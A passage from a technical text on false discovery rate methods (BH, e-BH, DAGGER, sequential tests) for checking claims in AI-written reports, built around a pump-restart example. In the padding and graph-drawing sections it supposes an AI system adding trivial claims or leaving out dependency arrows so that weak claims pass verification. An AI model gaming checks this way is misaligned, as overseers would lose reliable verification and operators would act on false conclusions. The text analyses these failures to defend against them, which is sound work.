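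The estimate is conservative because it assumes all m claims are false. If only m₀ are false, BH keeps the FDR at or below a × m₀/m. With a = 10% and five false claims out of ten, the bound is 5%.

BH also needs a large reference set. With only 19 known false claims, every p-value would be a multiple of 0.05. BH could accept claims from a list of ten only if at least five scored better than all 19 false claims, or all ten scored better than at least 18 of them.

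### When the claims depend on one another

BH's guarantee holds if the p-values are independent. It also holds under positive regression dependence on a subset, which *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) defines formally. Roughly, as the p-value of a false claim rises, high p-values for other claims must not become less likely. Sharing one calibration set creates this kind of dependence, as Bates and colleagues showed for outlier tests.

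Claims in an argument can easily violate the condition. Suppose two claims name different pipes as the cause of the same pressure drop, and the verifier divides its confidence between them. A low p-value for one then tends to come with a high p-value for the other, even if both claims are false.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction makes BH valid under any dependence between the claims by dividing the target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For ten claims the divisor is 2.93, so every limit shrinks to about a third of its BH value and the procedure accepts only A and B. Here it accepts no more claims than Bonferroni, which gives a stronger guarantee.

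Wang and Ramdas avoided the correction by starting from e-values. Their procedure, e-BH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the last position k where the e-value is at least m/(a × k). It accepts every claim up to that position.

The e-values in the table come from three pass-or-flag verifiers, each of which passes 10% of false claims and 80% of sound ones. As before, a pass is worth 8 and a flag about 0.22. Multiplying the three results gives 512 for a claim that all three pass and 14.2 for a claim that only two pass. On this list, e-BH accepts A, B and C. If G and H had also received two passes, eight claims would have had e-values of at least 14.2. The limit in eighth position is 12.5, so e-BH would have accepted all eight.

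The proof that e-BH controls the FDR is short. Let R be the number of accepted claims.

1. Each false claim that e-BH accepts adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion (FDP).
2. e-BH accepts a claim only if its e-value e is at least m/(aR). Rearranged, this means 1/R ≤ a × e/m.
3. A false claim that e-BH does not accept adds nothing, which is also at most a × e/m.
4. So the FDP is at most a/m times the sum of the false claims' e-values.
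5. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most a × m₀/m.

The argument needs no assumption about dependence, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives the same bound and notes that e-BH is BH applied to 1/e. The argument fails for ordinary p-values because it would need 1/p to have an expected value of at most 1, and that expected value is infinite when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

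e-BH allows any dependence between claims, but the products in the table are valid only if each verifier still passes at most 10% of false claims after the other verifiers have passed them. If the three verifiers tend to miss the same errors, the utility has to average their e-values instead. The average can't exceed 8, and with ten claims and a 10% target, e-BH never accepts a claim with an e-value below 10, so it would accept none of them.

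The e-BH procedure also loses power. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (Sun, Cai and Zhong, 2025) traces much of this loss to the second and third steps of the proof, which lose nothing only when every e-value is either zero or exactly at the limit. Claim C has an e-value of 512 but needs only 33.3, and the excess is wasted. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the actual FDR is often far below the target for this reason.

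Converting p-values into e-values gives worse results. With the conversion 0.5/√p, claim A's e-value is only 15.8, and e-BH accepts none of the ten claims. Wang and Ramdas therefore expect BH to do at least as well as e-BH when the e-values come from p-values, and e-BH to be useful when the evidence starts out as e-values.

Some of the lost power can be recovered with "closed" versions of e-BH, which build on the work of Xu and colleagues. In *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values*, Sun and Wang (2026) prove that for any method that controls the FDR with arbitrary e-values, some closed version accepts at least as much on every input.

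### What counts as a discovery

An FDR bound can limit misplaced trust or needless alarms, depending on what a method treats as a discovery. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) selects whole outputs, while *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters the claims in image descriptions. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) raises alarms about AI agents that run an electricity grid, and *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests reports about how a model behaves.

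| Work | Discovery | False discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues | An output selected as trustworthy | A selected output that fails the criterion |
| Atabuzzaman and colleagues | A claim kept in a description | A kept claim that the image doesn't support |
| Bahi and Masrur | A claim flagged as wrong | A flag on a sound claim |
| Madras and colleagues | A reported pattern of behaviour | A reported pattern that doesn't hold |

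Whole outputs are the easiest case, because answers to unrelated questions don't depend on one another. Gui and colleagues train a small model to predict whether an answer is correct, mostly from how well it agrees with 19 other answers to the same question. They compute a p-value for each new answer and apply BH to 500 answers at once.

Their p-value differs slightly from the one used for the leaks. It counts the wrong calibration answers that scored at least as well as the new one, adds 1, and divides by 1 plus the number of all calibration answers, not just the wrong ones. This makes the p-value smaller when wrong answers are rare, which removes the waste from treating every claim as false.

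On 8,000 trivia questions, the average FDR over 500 repetitions stayed at or below every target from 5% to 95%. At a 5% target, the method selected about half of the correct answers by LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none by OPT-13B, a weaker model. Gui and colleagues also tried accepting answers based on the probability the model gave them, for example at least 95% for a 5% target. This missed the targets and found fewer correct answers. For chest X-ray reports, an output counted as trustworthy if at least 12 of 14 findings matched a radiologist's report. BH again kept the FDR at or below its targets, and about 500 labelled scans were enough.

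The guarantee covers correctness only as the criterion defines it. For the trivia questions, an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer scored at least 0.3.

Filtering claims within an output is harder to calibrate because removing a true claim raises the false share, so the share doesn't always fall as the threshold tightens. Atabuzzaman and colleagues therefore measure the average false share on 400 labelled images at every possible threshold, instead of using BH or the ranking argument from the previous section. They add a margin for sampling error and choose the loosest threshold that still meets the target. Because they try up to 20,000 thresholds, a nominal target of 10% guarantees only that the average false share is at most 17%, with 90% probability over the calibration images.

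Their best score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a claim from its own description is true. With LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on everyday photographs, the average false share after filtering was 5.4%. The filter removed 97% of the false claims, but about 59% of the claims it removed were true. It also removed every claim from a quarter of the descriptions, and these count as having no false claims. Among the rest, the average false share was about 7%.

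The same adjustment greatly changes the result for a weaker score on pictures of birds, cars and dogs. The reported false share was 5.2%, but 91% of the descriptions were empty. In the ten or so that still contained claims, well over half of the claims were false on average.

GridAnchor tests claims that share a cause. Three AI agents forecast electricity demand, estimate the state of the grid and dispatch power every 15 minutes. A verifier scores each of their claims, about 300 per step, against physical measurements. Bahi and Masrur give each claim a p-value against the null hypothesis that it is *sound*, then apply BH at 10%. A low FDR here means that few of the flags fall on sound claims. It doesn't limit how many wrong claims are accepted, so an overseer who cares about that would need a different error rate.

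| Steps in the simulation | FDR with a 10% target |
|---|---|
| No injected error | 10.7% |
| Injected error present | 46.8% |
| All steps | 18.1% |

The guarantee failed when errors were injected, which is when the utility would most need it. An error in one claim disturbs the physical checks on neighbouring claims, so sound claims also look wrong and no longer resemble the sound claims in the calibration set. Bahi and Masrur had called the independence assumption an idealisation and used the theorem to motivate the design, not to guarantee its performance.

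The overall 18.1% understates how often flags were wrong, because steps with no flags count as zero. In steps where the verifier flagged anything, an average of 85% of the flagged claims were sound. BH was still much better than no correction. In the one run that compared them, testing each claim separately at 10% gave an FDR of 98.4%, against 19.0% with BH.

Whether a rule like BH bounds an FDR depends on the hypotheses it tests. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli limits to several uncertainty scores for a single question, and its method raises an alarm if any score passes. This bounds the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of an alarm when the model's answers are sound, rather than an FDR.

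### Testing what an AI auditor reports

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied AI agents that prompt a target model and report patterns in its behaviour, such as the conditions under which it draws cats of a certain colour. An agent can wrongly report a general rule based on a few striking examples. Five existing methods, none of which used a statistical test, had false discovery rates between 40% and nearly 100% across two text tasks and three image tasks.

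Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so the researchers estimated these rates by replication. They ran 100 new queries for each reported pattern and used the resulting p-values to estimate how many patterns were real.

Their first remedy was to let each agent explore with half of its queries and to use the other half to test its reports, applying e-BH with a target FDR of 10%. e-BH suits this setting because two reported patterns may overlap in any number of ways. The FDR fell to about the target, though it stayed above 10% on some tasks, possibly because some reports were too vague to test properly. The agents also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries.

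Part of that loss comes from the number m in the e-BH limit. The proof treats m as fixed, but if an agent can stop searching once the evidence looks good, m depends on the e-values and the last step of the proof fails. Such a search therefore needs a maximum m set beforehand. An agent that could test 100 patterns but tests only 40 then has to meet limits 2.5 times as strict as if m had been fixed at 40.

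The proposed method, DISCO, uses the number of patterns actually tested. To make this safe, it restricts what the agent can learn from the results during the search. While choosing what to test next, the agent sees only a coarse grade for each pattern's e-value, and it must stop testing a pattern once the e-value reaches a ceiling (50 in the experiments) or after three rounds. DISCO also adjusts the target slightly to account for the chance that a false pattern reaches the ceiling. In the experiments, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with a 10% guarantee, and its average FDR stayed within the target.

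### Where a share misleads

An FDR of 10% permits a method to get nine outputs entirely right and every accepted claim in the tenth wrong. That may suit someone who works through all ten, but an operator who receives only the tenth does not benefit from the accuracy of the other nine. Song, Jin and Candès's main objection to the FDR in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) is that it is an average over repetitions, while a user has one set of results and wants to know about that set.

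If the mistakes are spread out instead, and each report has eight accepted claims, the same 10% allows one false claim in 80% of reports. One false claim in eight is 12.5%, and 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%.

Short outputs, however, make the limit stricter than it appears when someone sets it on each output instead of on the average. A 10% limit on each report allows no errors in a report with eight accepted claims, so for the pump report the utility might as well ask for a per-output guarantee. The limit allows one error once a report has ten accepted claims and two once it has 20.

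Under BH, padding also makes it easier for doubtful claims to pass. Suppose the AI system adds ten trivial statements to the list of leaks, each with a p-value of 0.001. There are now 20 claims, and F moves from sixth to 16th position, which raises its limit from 0.06 to 0.08. BH now accepts F, whose p-value is 0.078. With 90 trivial statements, BH accepts G as well, so it accepts the same seven leaks as an uncorrected test at 10%. e-BH has the same weakness. Adding ten trivial statements, each with an e-value of 512, is enough for it to accept D, E and F.

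The guarantee still holds for the padded list as a whole, but it no longer limits the share of reported leaks that are false. The engineer needs that limit because she digs only for the leaks. The utility can prevent this problem by deciding which kinds of claim go on the list before any checking starts, and by leaving out anything nobody will act on. The AI system that writes the claims shouldn't make that choice.

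### Exceedance guarantees, weights and pooling

An exceedance guarantee addresses the complaint about averages by limiting how often the share in one batch can exceed a set level. Song and colleagues obtain one for conformal p-values by simulation. If false claims are exchangeable with the calibration claims, the joint distribution of their p-values depends only on how random numbers rank against one another, so a computer can generate as many examples as needed. The method uses these examples to draw a curve that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, stays above the share of false claims that pass, at all thresholds simultaneously.

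Suppose the utility checks 200 claims, and the curve allows at most eight false claims with p-values of 0.01 or less. If 100 claims pass at that threshold, at most 8% of them are false. The curve covers all thresholds together, so the engineer can choose a threshold after seeing the results. Ordinary BH loses its guarantee if she changes the target after seeing how many claims it accepts.

This is enough when someone acts on one long batch and needs that batch to be good. It helps little with a short report and does nothing to prevent padding. It also assumes that all the false claims are jointly exchangeable, which seems hard to defend for claims from one chain of reasoning, where a single stuck sensor can make several of them false. Claims drawn from separate reports fit this assumption better.

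Weights address the fact that some mistakes cost more than others. *Weighted False Discovery Rate Control in Large-Scale Multiple Testing* (2015) gives the definition that Benjamini and Hochberg proposed in 1997. Each claim i has a weight wᵢ for the severity of accepting it wrongly, and the weighted share is

(total weight of false accepted claims) ÷ (total weight of accepted claims),

or zero if the accepted weight is zero. The weighted FDR is its expected value. *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing* (2017) warns against confusing it with weighted BH, which attaches weights to the p-values and leaves the definition of the error rate alone.

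Suppose a crew replaces ten pipe sections, nine of them 10 metres long and one 110 metres. If only the long one did not need replacing, the ordinary false share is 10%, but the crew wasted 55% of its digging. The utility pays by the metre, so it can weight each section by length, which makes the weighted FDR the expected share of wasted metres. Trivial claims get a weight of zero, so adding them does not change the share.

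The e-BH proof still holds if total weights replace the counts. A claim then needs an e-value of at least W/(a × W_R), where W is the weight of the whole list and W_R the weight of the accepted claims. To be accepted alone, the long section needs an e-value of 200/(0.1 × 110), or about 18, while a short one needs 200. The bigger job needs less evidence because its weight counts in the denominator of the weighted FDR as well as the numerator. A weighted FDR therefore suits resources that the utility spends in proportion to the weights, such as metres dug or hours of inspection. A large weight is no substitute for a separate limit on a single dangerous recommendation.

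Pooling claims from many reports removes the small-output effect, since one error hardly changes the false share of 1,000 accepted claims. If errors are independent and 10% of accepted claims are false on average, the false share among 1,000 has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. This rises to three points if the claims come in groups of ten that are all true or all false. Pooling is enough when people use the whole pool, such as a month's list of places to dig. It isn't enough for an operator who acts on one report, because the errors may be concentrated in that report.

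The utility can avoid this by pooling recommendations instead of claims. It can treat each restart recommendation and its whole supporting set as a single hypothesis, label it flawed if anything in the set is false, and apply the method of Gui and colleagues to several hundred reports at once. Each report then counts once, whatever its length, so padding a report doesn't help. A 10% FDR means that, on average, at most a tenth of the accepted restart recommendations are flawed. By the acting rule, that is tolerable if a mistaken restart does at most nine times as much harm as a correct one does good.

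## Testing claims in the order in which they depend on each other

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) ignores how the claims in an argument depend on each other, so it can accept the claim that the valve caused the pressure fall (C4) while flagging the claim that the valve closed (C2). The utility can prevent this by accepting a claim only if it has already accepted all of the claim's premises, which is the rule used in conformal filtering with a deducibility graph.

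The rule saves work because nobody has to check C6 once C4 has failed. It also limits where a false acceptance can begin, so the utility can test many claims less strictly and keep the same guarantee.

### The first false step in a chain

Take the 12-step procedure for flushing a water main, and suppose that each step rests on the one before it. A fixed-sequence test goes through the steps in order. It accepts a step if the p-value is at or below a level a, and it stops for good at the first step that fails. The per-output error rate is then at most a, however long the chain is:

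1. If every step is sound, there is nothing false to accept.
2. Otherwise, one step is the first false one. Its position depends on the procedure the AI system wrote and has nothing to do with the verifier's scores.
3. The test can't reach any later false step without accepting this one first.
4. It accepts this step only if the step's p-value is at or below a, which has a probability of at most a.

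Only one p-value matters in this argument, so the others can depend on it in any way. With a 10% target, the Bonferroni correction would test each of the 12 steps at 0.83%, while the fixed-sequence test uses the full 10% for every step. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing*, cite a 1995 paper for this guarantee.

The disadvantage is that one false alarm ends the test. If the verifier has a 90% chance of passing each sound step, independently of the others, it accepts all 12 steps of a sound procedure only 28% of the time. Lynch and colleagues also describe tests that continue until a preset number of steps have failed. These tests help when the order is only a guess about which hypotheses are most promising, but in an argument, the steps after a failed one lose their support.

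Because everything before the first false step is sound, that step must be ungrounded or invalid and can't merely propagate an earlier error. The verifier therefore needs valid p-values only for these two kinds of error. A checker that assumes all earlier steps are correct is enough, as are calibration labels that mark only the earliest error, like those in ProcessBench. With 99 first errors from past procedures and a 10% target, a new step passes if at most nine of those errors scored as low as it did or lower.

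This is nearly the same as CROP, which keeps the steps before the first bad score, except that the 10% limit applies only to flawed procedures, however rare they are.

### Accepting the whole chain or none of it

Sometimes part of a chain is no use. If the control program will run the flushing procedure only as a whole, the utility can accept the procedure if every step's p-value is at or below a, which Rubin calls conjunction testing. This is an intersection-union test, whose theory Roger Berger set out in 1982. Its single null hypothesis is that at least one step is false. *Inference for a Large Directed Acyclic Graph with Unspecified Interventions* uses this form to test for a causal pathway. The null hypothesis is that some link is missing, and the alternative is that every link is present.

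The intersection-union test accepts a whole chain in exactly the same cases as the fixed-sequence test, so its error rate is also at most a. If a chain fails partway, the fixed-sequence test also returns the steps before the first failure. On a single chain, it does this without raising the error bound or accepting whole chains less often.

### Sharing the level between branches

Allowing partial results can raise the per-output error rate when a report branches. The pump report can contain several first errors, because a mistake about the valve doesn't affect the claims about the tank. If C1, C2 and C3 are all false and the utility tests each at 10%, the per-output error rate could be as high as 30%, because the utility could wrongly accept any of the three.

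In 2008, Nicolai Meinshausen proposed a way to divide the level among hypotheses arranged in a tree, where each has at most one parent. He wanted to find which of many correlated variables affect an outcome. His method tests the whole group of variables first, then smaller and smaller groups, and gives each group a share of the level in proportion to the number of leaves (end points of the tree) below it. But an argument usually runs the other way, from many premises to one conclusion, so its claims have several parents. Meijer and Goeman extended Meinshausen's method to graphs of this kind in *A multiple testing method for hypotheses structured in a directed acyclic graph* (2015).

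We can calculate the shares by working backwards from the conclusion. Each final claim starts with a weight of 1 and passes it back along the arrows, split equally among its premises. C8 passes 0.5 to C6 and 0.5 to C7. C4 receives 0.5 from C6 and passes 0.25 each to C1 and C2. A claim's level is its weight times the target, divided by the number of final claims (one here). The table applies this to the pump report with a 10% target and illustrative p-values.

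| Claim | Rests on | Weight | Level | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: Pressure fell at 02:10 | plant records | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.01 | accepted |
| C2: Valve A closed at 02:05 | plant records | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.03 | failed |
| C3: The tank sensor reads correctly | plant records | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | accepted |
| C4: The valve caused the fall | C1, C2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | not tested |
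| C5: The tank is below its safe level | C3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | accepted |
| C6: Reopen valve A | C4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | not tested |
| C7: Refill the tank | C5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | accepted |
| C8: Restart the pump at 06:00 | C6, C7 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | not tested |

The proof that the per-output error rate is at most 10% uses first errors, which are false claims that rest only on sound ones. The method can't accept any false claim without accepting a first error. Two first errors never lie on the same path of arrows, because the later one would rest on a false claim. Weight that flows back through one first error therefore never flows through another, so the weights of all the first errors add up to at most 1, and their levels to at most 10%. The chance that the method accepts any of them is at most the sum of their levels, however the p-values depend on each other.

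A level of 0.025 needs a reference set of at least 39 known errors.

### Passing on unused levels

These fixed levels are stricter than necessary. Goeman and Solari (2010), in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*, show that a method can loosen its levels as it goes along, on two conditions:

- Accepting more claims never makes the level for a remaining claim stricter.
- If the method had accepted exactly the sound claims and nothing else, its chance of accepting a false claim in the next step would be at most a.

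Under the second condition, the method can test each claim on the assumption that everything accepted so far is sound. If that assumption is wrong, the method has already made its first false acceptance, which the error rate includes.

In the pump report, C1 passes at 0.025. If C1 is sound, the valve branch can contain only one first error, so C2 can be tested at the branch's full 0.05, and it passes with a p-value of 0.03. C4 initially fails at 0.05. In the tank branch, C3, C5 and C7 all pass. If they are sound, that branch contains no first error, so its 0.05 can be added to the valve branch's, for a total of 0.10. C4 and C6 pass at that level, but C8 fails because its p-value is 0.40.

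The utility now accepts seven claims instead of four, with the same 10% limit on the chance of accepting any false one. BH at a 10% target would accept only six, leaving out C6 and C8, even though its guarantee is weaker. The graph allows more acceptances under the stronger guarantee because it restricts where an error can start. Goeman and Solari also use their principle to improve Meinshausen's method for trees.

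If the utility cares only about the restart, it can skip the weights and apply the intersection-union test to all eight claims, testing each at 0.10. It would then give up the option of refilling the tank when the valve diagnosis fails.

### Limiting the false share on a chain

The same reasoning gives a method for the false discovery rate (FDR). On a chain of N steps, suppose step i is the first false one. All the steps from i onwards then count as false, because they rest on it, and there are N − i + 1 of them. If the test accepts the whole chain, their share is (N − i + 1)/N. If the test stops sooner, the share is smaller. So

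FDR ≤ P(step i passes) × (N − i + 1)/N.

To keep this at or below a, the test can use a level for step i of

aN/(N − i + 1),

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. In other words, it divides the target by the share of the chain that would be false if the first error were at step i. An error at step 1 would spoil everything, so step 1 gets no extra allowance. Later errors spoil less, so the test can be more lenient. For a chain of ten steps and a 10% target, the levels are:

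| Step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share false if the first error is here | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Level | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The level for step 10 is 1, so once the first nine steps have passed, the test accepts the conclusion whatever the evidence for it. If those nine steps are sound and pass but the conclusion is false, the reader always receives the false conclusion. One in ten accepted claims is then false, which is the most that a 10% FDR allows.

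Lynch and colleagues, who derived these levels, prove that the guarantee holds under any dependence and that raising even one of the levels would break it. The worst case in their proof is a chain in which the sound steps always pass and the false ones all have the same p-value, so they pass or fail together. This would be unusual in most statistical work, but it seems close to normal for an argument, because once a verifier has missed a stuck sensor, the claims that follow from the sensor's reading usually look fine.

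For this reason, the utility should be wary of the looser levels, ia/(1 + (i − 1)a), that the same paper gives for independent p-values. With a 10% target, the level at step 2 is 0.18. If the first error is at step 2 and the verifier then passes everything that follows from it, the FDR is 0.18 × 90%, or about 16%.

### From trees to graphs

In 2008, Daniel Yekutieli published a method for controlling the FDR on trees. It runs BH separately on each group of hypotheses with the same parent, and its proof requires independent p-values. Lynch and Guo (2016), in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses*, replaced this with a method that also controls the FDR under the positive dependence that BH allows. Their method combines Meinshausen's leaf weights with the allowance from the chain.

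The three methods were compared at a 5% target on a tree with one claim at the top, two below it and four at the bottom. Four claims had strong evidence, with p-values of 0.01 for the top claim, 0.008 for one middle claim, and 0.03 and 0.05 for the two claims below that one. The other three claims had p-values of 0.6 or more. All three methods accepted the top claim and the middle claim with strong evidence. Only the new method accepted the two bottom claims with strong evidence, which it tested at 0.05. Meinshausen's method tested them at 0.0125, which is reasonable given that it offers the stricter per-output guarantee.

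If the p-values can depend on one another in any way, Lynch and Guo divide the significance levels by a correction, which for this tree is 1 at the top, 1.2 in the middle and 1.76 at the bottom. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction for an unordered list of seven claims divides every significance level by 2.59, so knowing the order also reduces the correction needed for dependence.

Ramdas, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DAGGER*, extended the method to graphs in which a claim can have several premises. DAGGER first sorts the claims by depth, which is the number of claims on the longest path of arrows leading to a claim, including the claim itself. In the pump report, C1 to C3 have depth 1, C4 and C5 depth 2, C6 and C7 depth 3, and C8 depth 4. It then tests one depth at a time, and skips any claim with a premise that it hasn't accepted. The level for a claim is

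a × (l/L) × (m + r + R − 1)/m,

where

- a is the target FDR;
- l is the claim's weight, calculated as before, and L is the number of final claims;
- m is the claim's size, which is 1 for the claim itself plus the sizes of the claims that rest directly on it, with each of those sizes split equally among that claim's premises;
- R is the number of claims already accepted at earlier depths;
- r is the number of claims accepted at the current depth. As in BH, DAGGER uses the largest r for which at least r claims pass.

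The last fraction in the formula generalizes the chain's allowance. If this claim is a first error, it can spoil at most m claims, counting shared ones in part. At least r + R − 1 other claims have passed, so the spoiled share is at most m/(m + r + R − 1). DAGGER divides the claim's part of the target by this bound. The formula reduces to aN/(N − i + 1) on a single chain and to BH for claims with no arrows between them.

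With a 10% target and the same p-values as before, DAGGER accepts all eight claims in the pump report:

| Claims | Weight (l) | Size (m) | Accepted so far (r + R) | DAGGER level | Fixed per-output level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, C2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| C3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.079 | 0.05 |
| C4, C5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| C6, C7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

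The levels depend on which claims have already passed. If C2 had failed, DAGGER would have skipped C4, C6 and C8, and tested C5 at 0.09 and C7 at 0.15.

### A conclusion that passes on almost no evidence

DAGGER tests C8, the restart, at a level of 0.80, so it accepts C8 with a p-value of 0.40. BH and every per-output method described here reject it. A false claim has up to a 40% chance of scoring at least that well, so the verifier's score is hardly any evidence that restarting the pump is right.

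DAGGER's guarantee still holds. If C1 to C7 are sound and C8 is false, accepting all eight claims makes 12.5% of the accepted claims false. Accepting all eight 80% of the time gives an FDR of 10%. *A New Approach for Large Scale Multiple Testing* (Guo, Lynch and Romano, 2018) shows that BH is equivalent to a Bonferroni correction that permits aR expected false acceptances, where R is the total number accepted. With eight accepted claims and a 10% target, that is 0.8 expected false acceptances, and all 0.8 can come from the conclusion when the other seven claims are sound.

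For any report with N claims and a single final conclusion, DAGGER tests the conclusion at level aN once every other claim has passed. With a 10% target, DAGGER then accepts the conclusion automatically if the report has ten or more claims. An AI system could exploit this by citing two obvious facts, such as the date and the name of the plant, as premises of C8. That would bring the pump report to ten claims and raise the level for C8 from 0.80 to 1. If the system left the two facts unconnected, they would count as final claims and take their own shares of the target, and the level for C8 would fall to 0.33.

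The FDR on a whole argument is therefore a poor guarantee for someone who acts on its conclusion, and following the dependency graph makes it worse for that person. BH applies the same limit to every claim, while DAGGER applies its loosest limit at the end of the argument, which is usually the part people use.

### How much DAGGER finds

Ramdas and colleagues measured DAGGER's power on the structure of the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that arranges the functions of genes from general to specific. They simulated p-values for the catalogue's 4,952 nodes and for a 494-node part of it. The target FDR was 20%, and the share of null hypotheses among the most specific nodes ranged from 15% to 95%.

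BH had the highest power, as expected, because it can accept a node whose parents have failed. DAGGER did better than two earlier FDR methods for graphs when most of the specific nodes were null. Methods that control the FDR also had more power than those that control the per-output rate when there were relatively many nulls.

On data from 72 leukaemia patients, DAGGER tested 307 functions related to cell division. With a target FDR of 0.1%, the version that allows any dependence accepted 177 of them, and the version that assumes positive dependence accepted 18 more. DAGGER took about 0.02 seconds, while the focus-level method took about four minutes. Goeman and Mansmann designed the focus-level method in 2008 to control the per-output rate on this kind of graph. Guo and colleagues describe it as starting from a set of hypotheses chosen in advance and expanding outwards as it rejects them.

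Following the graph's order doesn't always reduce power. In a simulation with two layers of 100 nodes, strong evidence in the top layer and weak evidence in the bottom one, DAGGER had more power than BH. However, with 500 nodes, it found a smaller share of the true effects when the graph had four layers than when it had two, because missing a true effect near the top prevents it from finding any below.

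These results may be too optimistic for arguments. A node near the top of the Gene Ontology stands for a large group of genes and summarises the groups below it, so if a specific group is linked to a disease, the general group is too. In the main simulations with independent p-values, the evidence was also strongest at the top. Premises don't summarise their conclusions, and they can be the hardest claims to verify. The sensor claim, C3, might be harder to check than the arithmetic from its reading to C5, and DAGGER accepts nothing in the tank branch until C3 has passed.

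### Borrowing evidence from later claims

One remedy for weak evidence at the top is to use the evidence below it. In *Smoothed Nested Testing on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Loper, Lei and colleagues (2019) combine each node's p-value with those of all its descendants before testing. One of their options converts the p-values to normal scores, adds them up and converts the total back into a p-value. Methods such as DAGGER can then use the smoothed values. In their simulations and an application to biological data, smoothing increased power substantially.

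The method assumes that if a node's null hypothesis is true, so are the null hypotheses of all its descendants. An argument meets that condition if a claim that rests on a false premise counts as unsupported. But smoothing also needs valid p-values for those descendants, and many verifiers can't provide them. Suppose the tank sensor is stuck, and the verifier finds no evidence either way and gives C3 a p-value of 0.5. The verifier then checks C5, C7 and C8 assuming their premises are true, and gives each a p-value of 0.01 because the inferences are good. Smoothing lowers C3's p-value from 0.5 to about 0.0002 because it counts good reasoning from the sensor reading as evidence that the sensor works.

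Smoothing makes more sense if someone checks the later claims independently. If a technician measures the tank and finds the level the sensor reported, the measurement is evidence for C3.

### Verifiers that check only the local step

DAGGER can run into the same problem. On a chain or a tree, its proof needs valid p-values only for first errors, so a verifier that assumes the premises are true is enough. But the proof for a general graph follows the arrows down from every sound claim and can reach a claim with one sound premise and one false one. That claim is unsupported, so the proof requires its p-value to behave like that of a false claim, but a verifier that checks only the local step will probably pass it.

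The FDR can then exceed the target. Suppose a report starts from 20 facts, one of them false. One claim rests on the false fact alone. A separate chain of 20 claims begins with one that rests on all 20 facts. Every inference is valid, so the verifier passes all of them, as well as the 19 true facts. Only the false fact can fail, and its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

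The false fact has a weight of 1.05 out of 2 and a size of 3. With a 10% target, DAGGER tests it at

0.10 × (1.05/2) × (3 + 19)/3 = 0.385.

If the false fact passes, so do the 21 claims that rest on it, and 22 of the 41 accepted claims are false or unsupported. The FDR is 0.385 × 22/41, or about 21%, twice the target. The formula underestimates the effect of the false fact because it attributes most of the long argument to the 19 sound facts, although one false fact is enough to leave the argument unsupported.

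The utility can fix this by giving each claim the largest p-value in its supporting set. This is an intersection-union test of everything the claim depends on. An unsupported claim always has a first error in its supporting set, so its new p-value is valid even if the verifier checks only local steps. In the example, the FDR falls to about 8%. The new p-values are strongly dependent because they share premises, so the safe choice is the version of DAGGER that allows arbitrary dependence.

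Dependence between p-values differs from dependence between claims. *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2025) also uses a "dependency graph", but that graph joins hypotheses whose p-values may be statistically related. Two claims checked by the same flawed program could be neighbours in it even if neither is a premise of the other.

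The per-output methods don't need the repair. Their proof involves only first errors, whatever the shape of the graph, so they work with a verifier that checks one step at a time.

### Graphs drawn by a model

All of these methods require the graph to be fixed before the tests begin. Ramdas and colleagues leave graphs that emerge during testing to future work. A language model usually has to draw the graph for an AI system's report, and it can leave out arrows.

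How much a missing arrow matters depends on the verifier. Suppose the model leaves out the arrow from C3 to C5. If the verifier judges whether C5 is true and supported all the way back to the plant records, its p-value is still valid when the sensor is stuck. The per-output guarantee then holds for any graph, as long as nobody changes the graph after seeing the scores. If the verifier checks only the local step, the missing arrow removes the protection, and the utility could flag C3 and still accept C5 and C7.

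Such omissions are probably common. GPT-4o found 90% of the true premises in the competition problems that Mukherjee and colleagues studied. If it found each of the pump report's seven arrows with that probability, independently, it would draw the complete graph less than half the time. Since an extra arrow does less harm than a missing one, the utility should include any doubtful arrow unless it comes from a trivial premise that would loosen DAGGER's level for the conclusion. The utility also shouldn't let the system that wrote the report draw the graph unchecked, because that system could keep a weak premise from blocking the claims that depend on it by leaving out its arrows.

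### When either of two premises is enough

Requiring every premise to pass is too strict when a claim has a second source of support. C5 has one if a worker has also looked into the tank. Ramdas and colleagues mention a rule that requires at least one premise to pass, but they leave it to future work.

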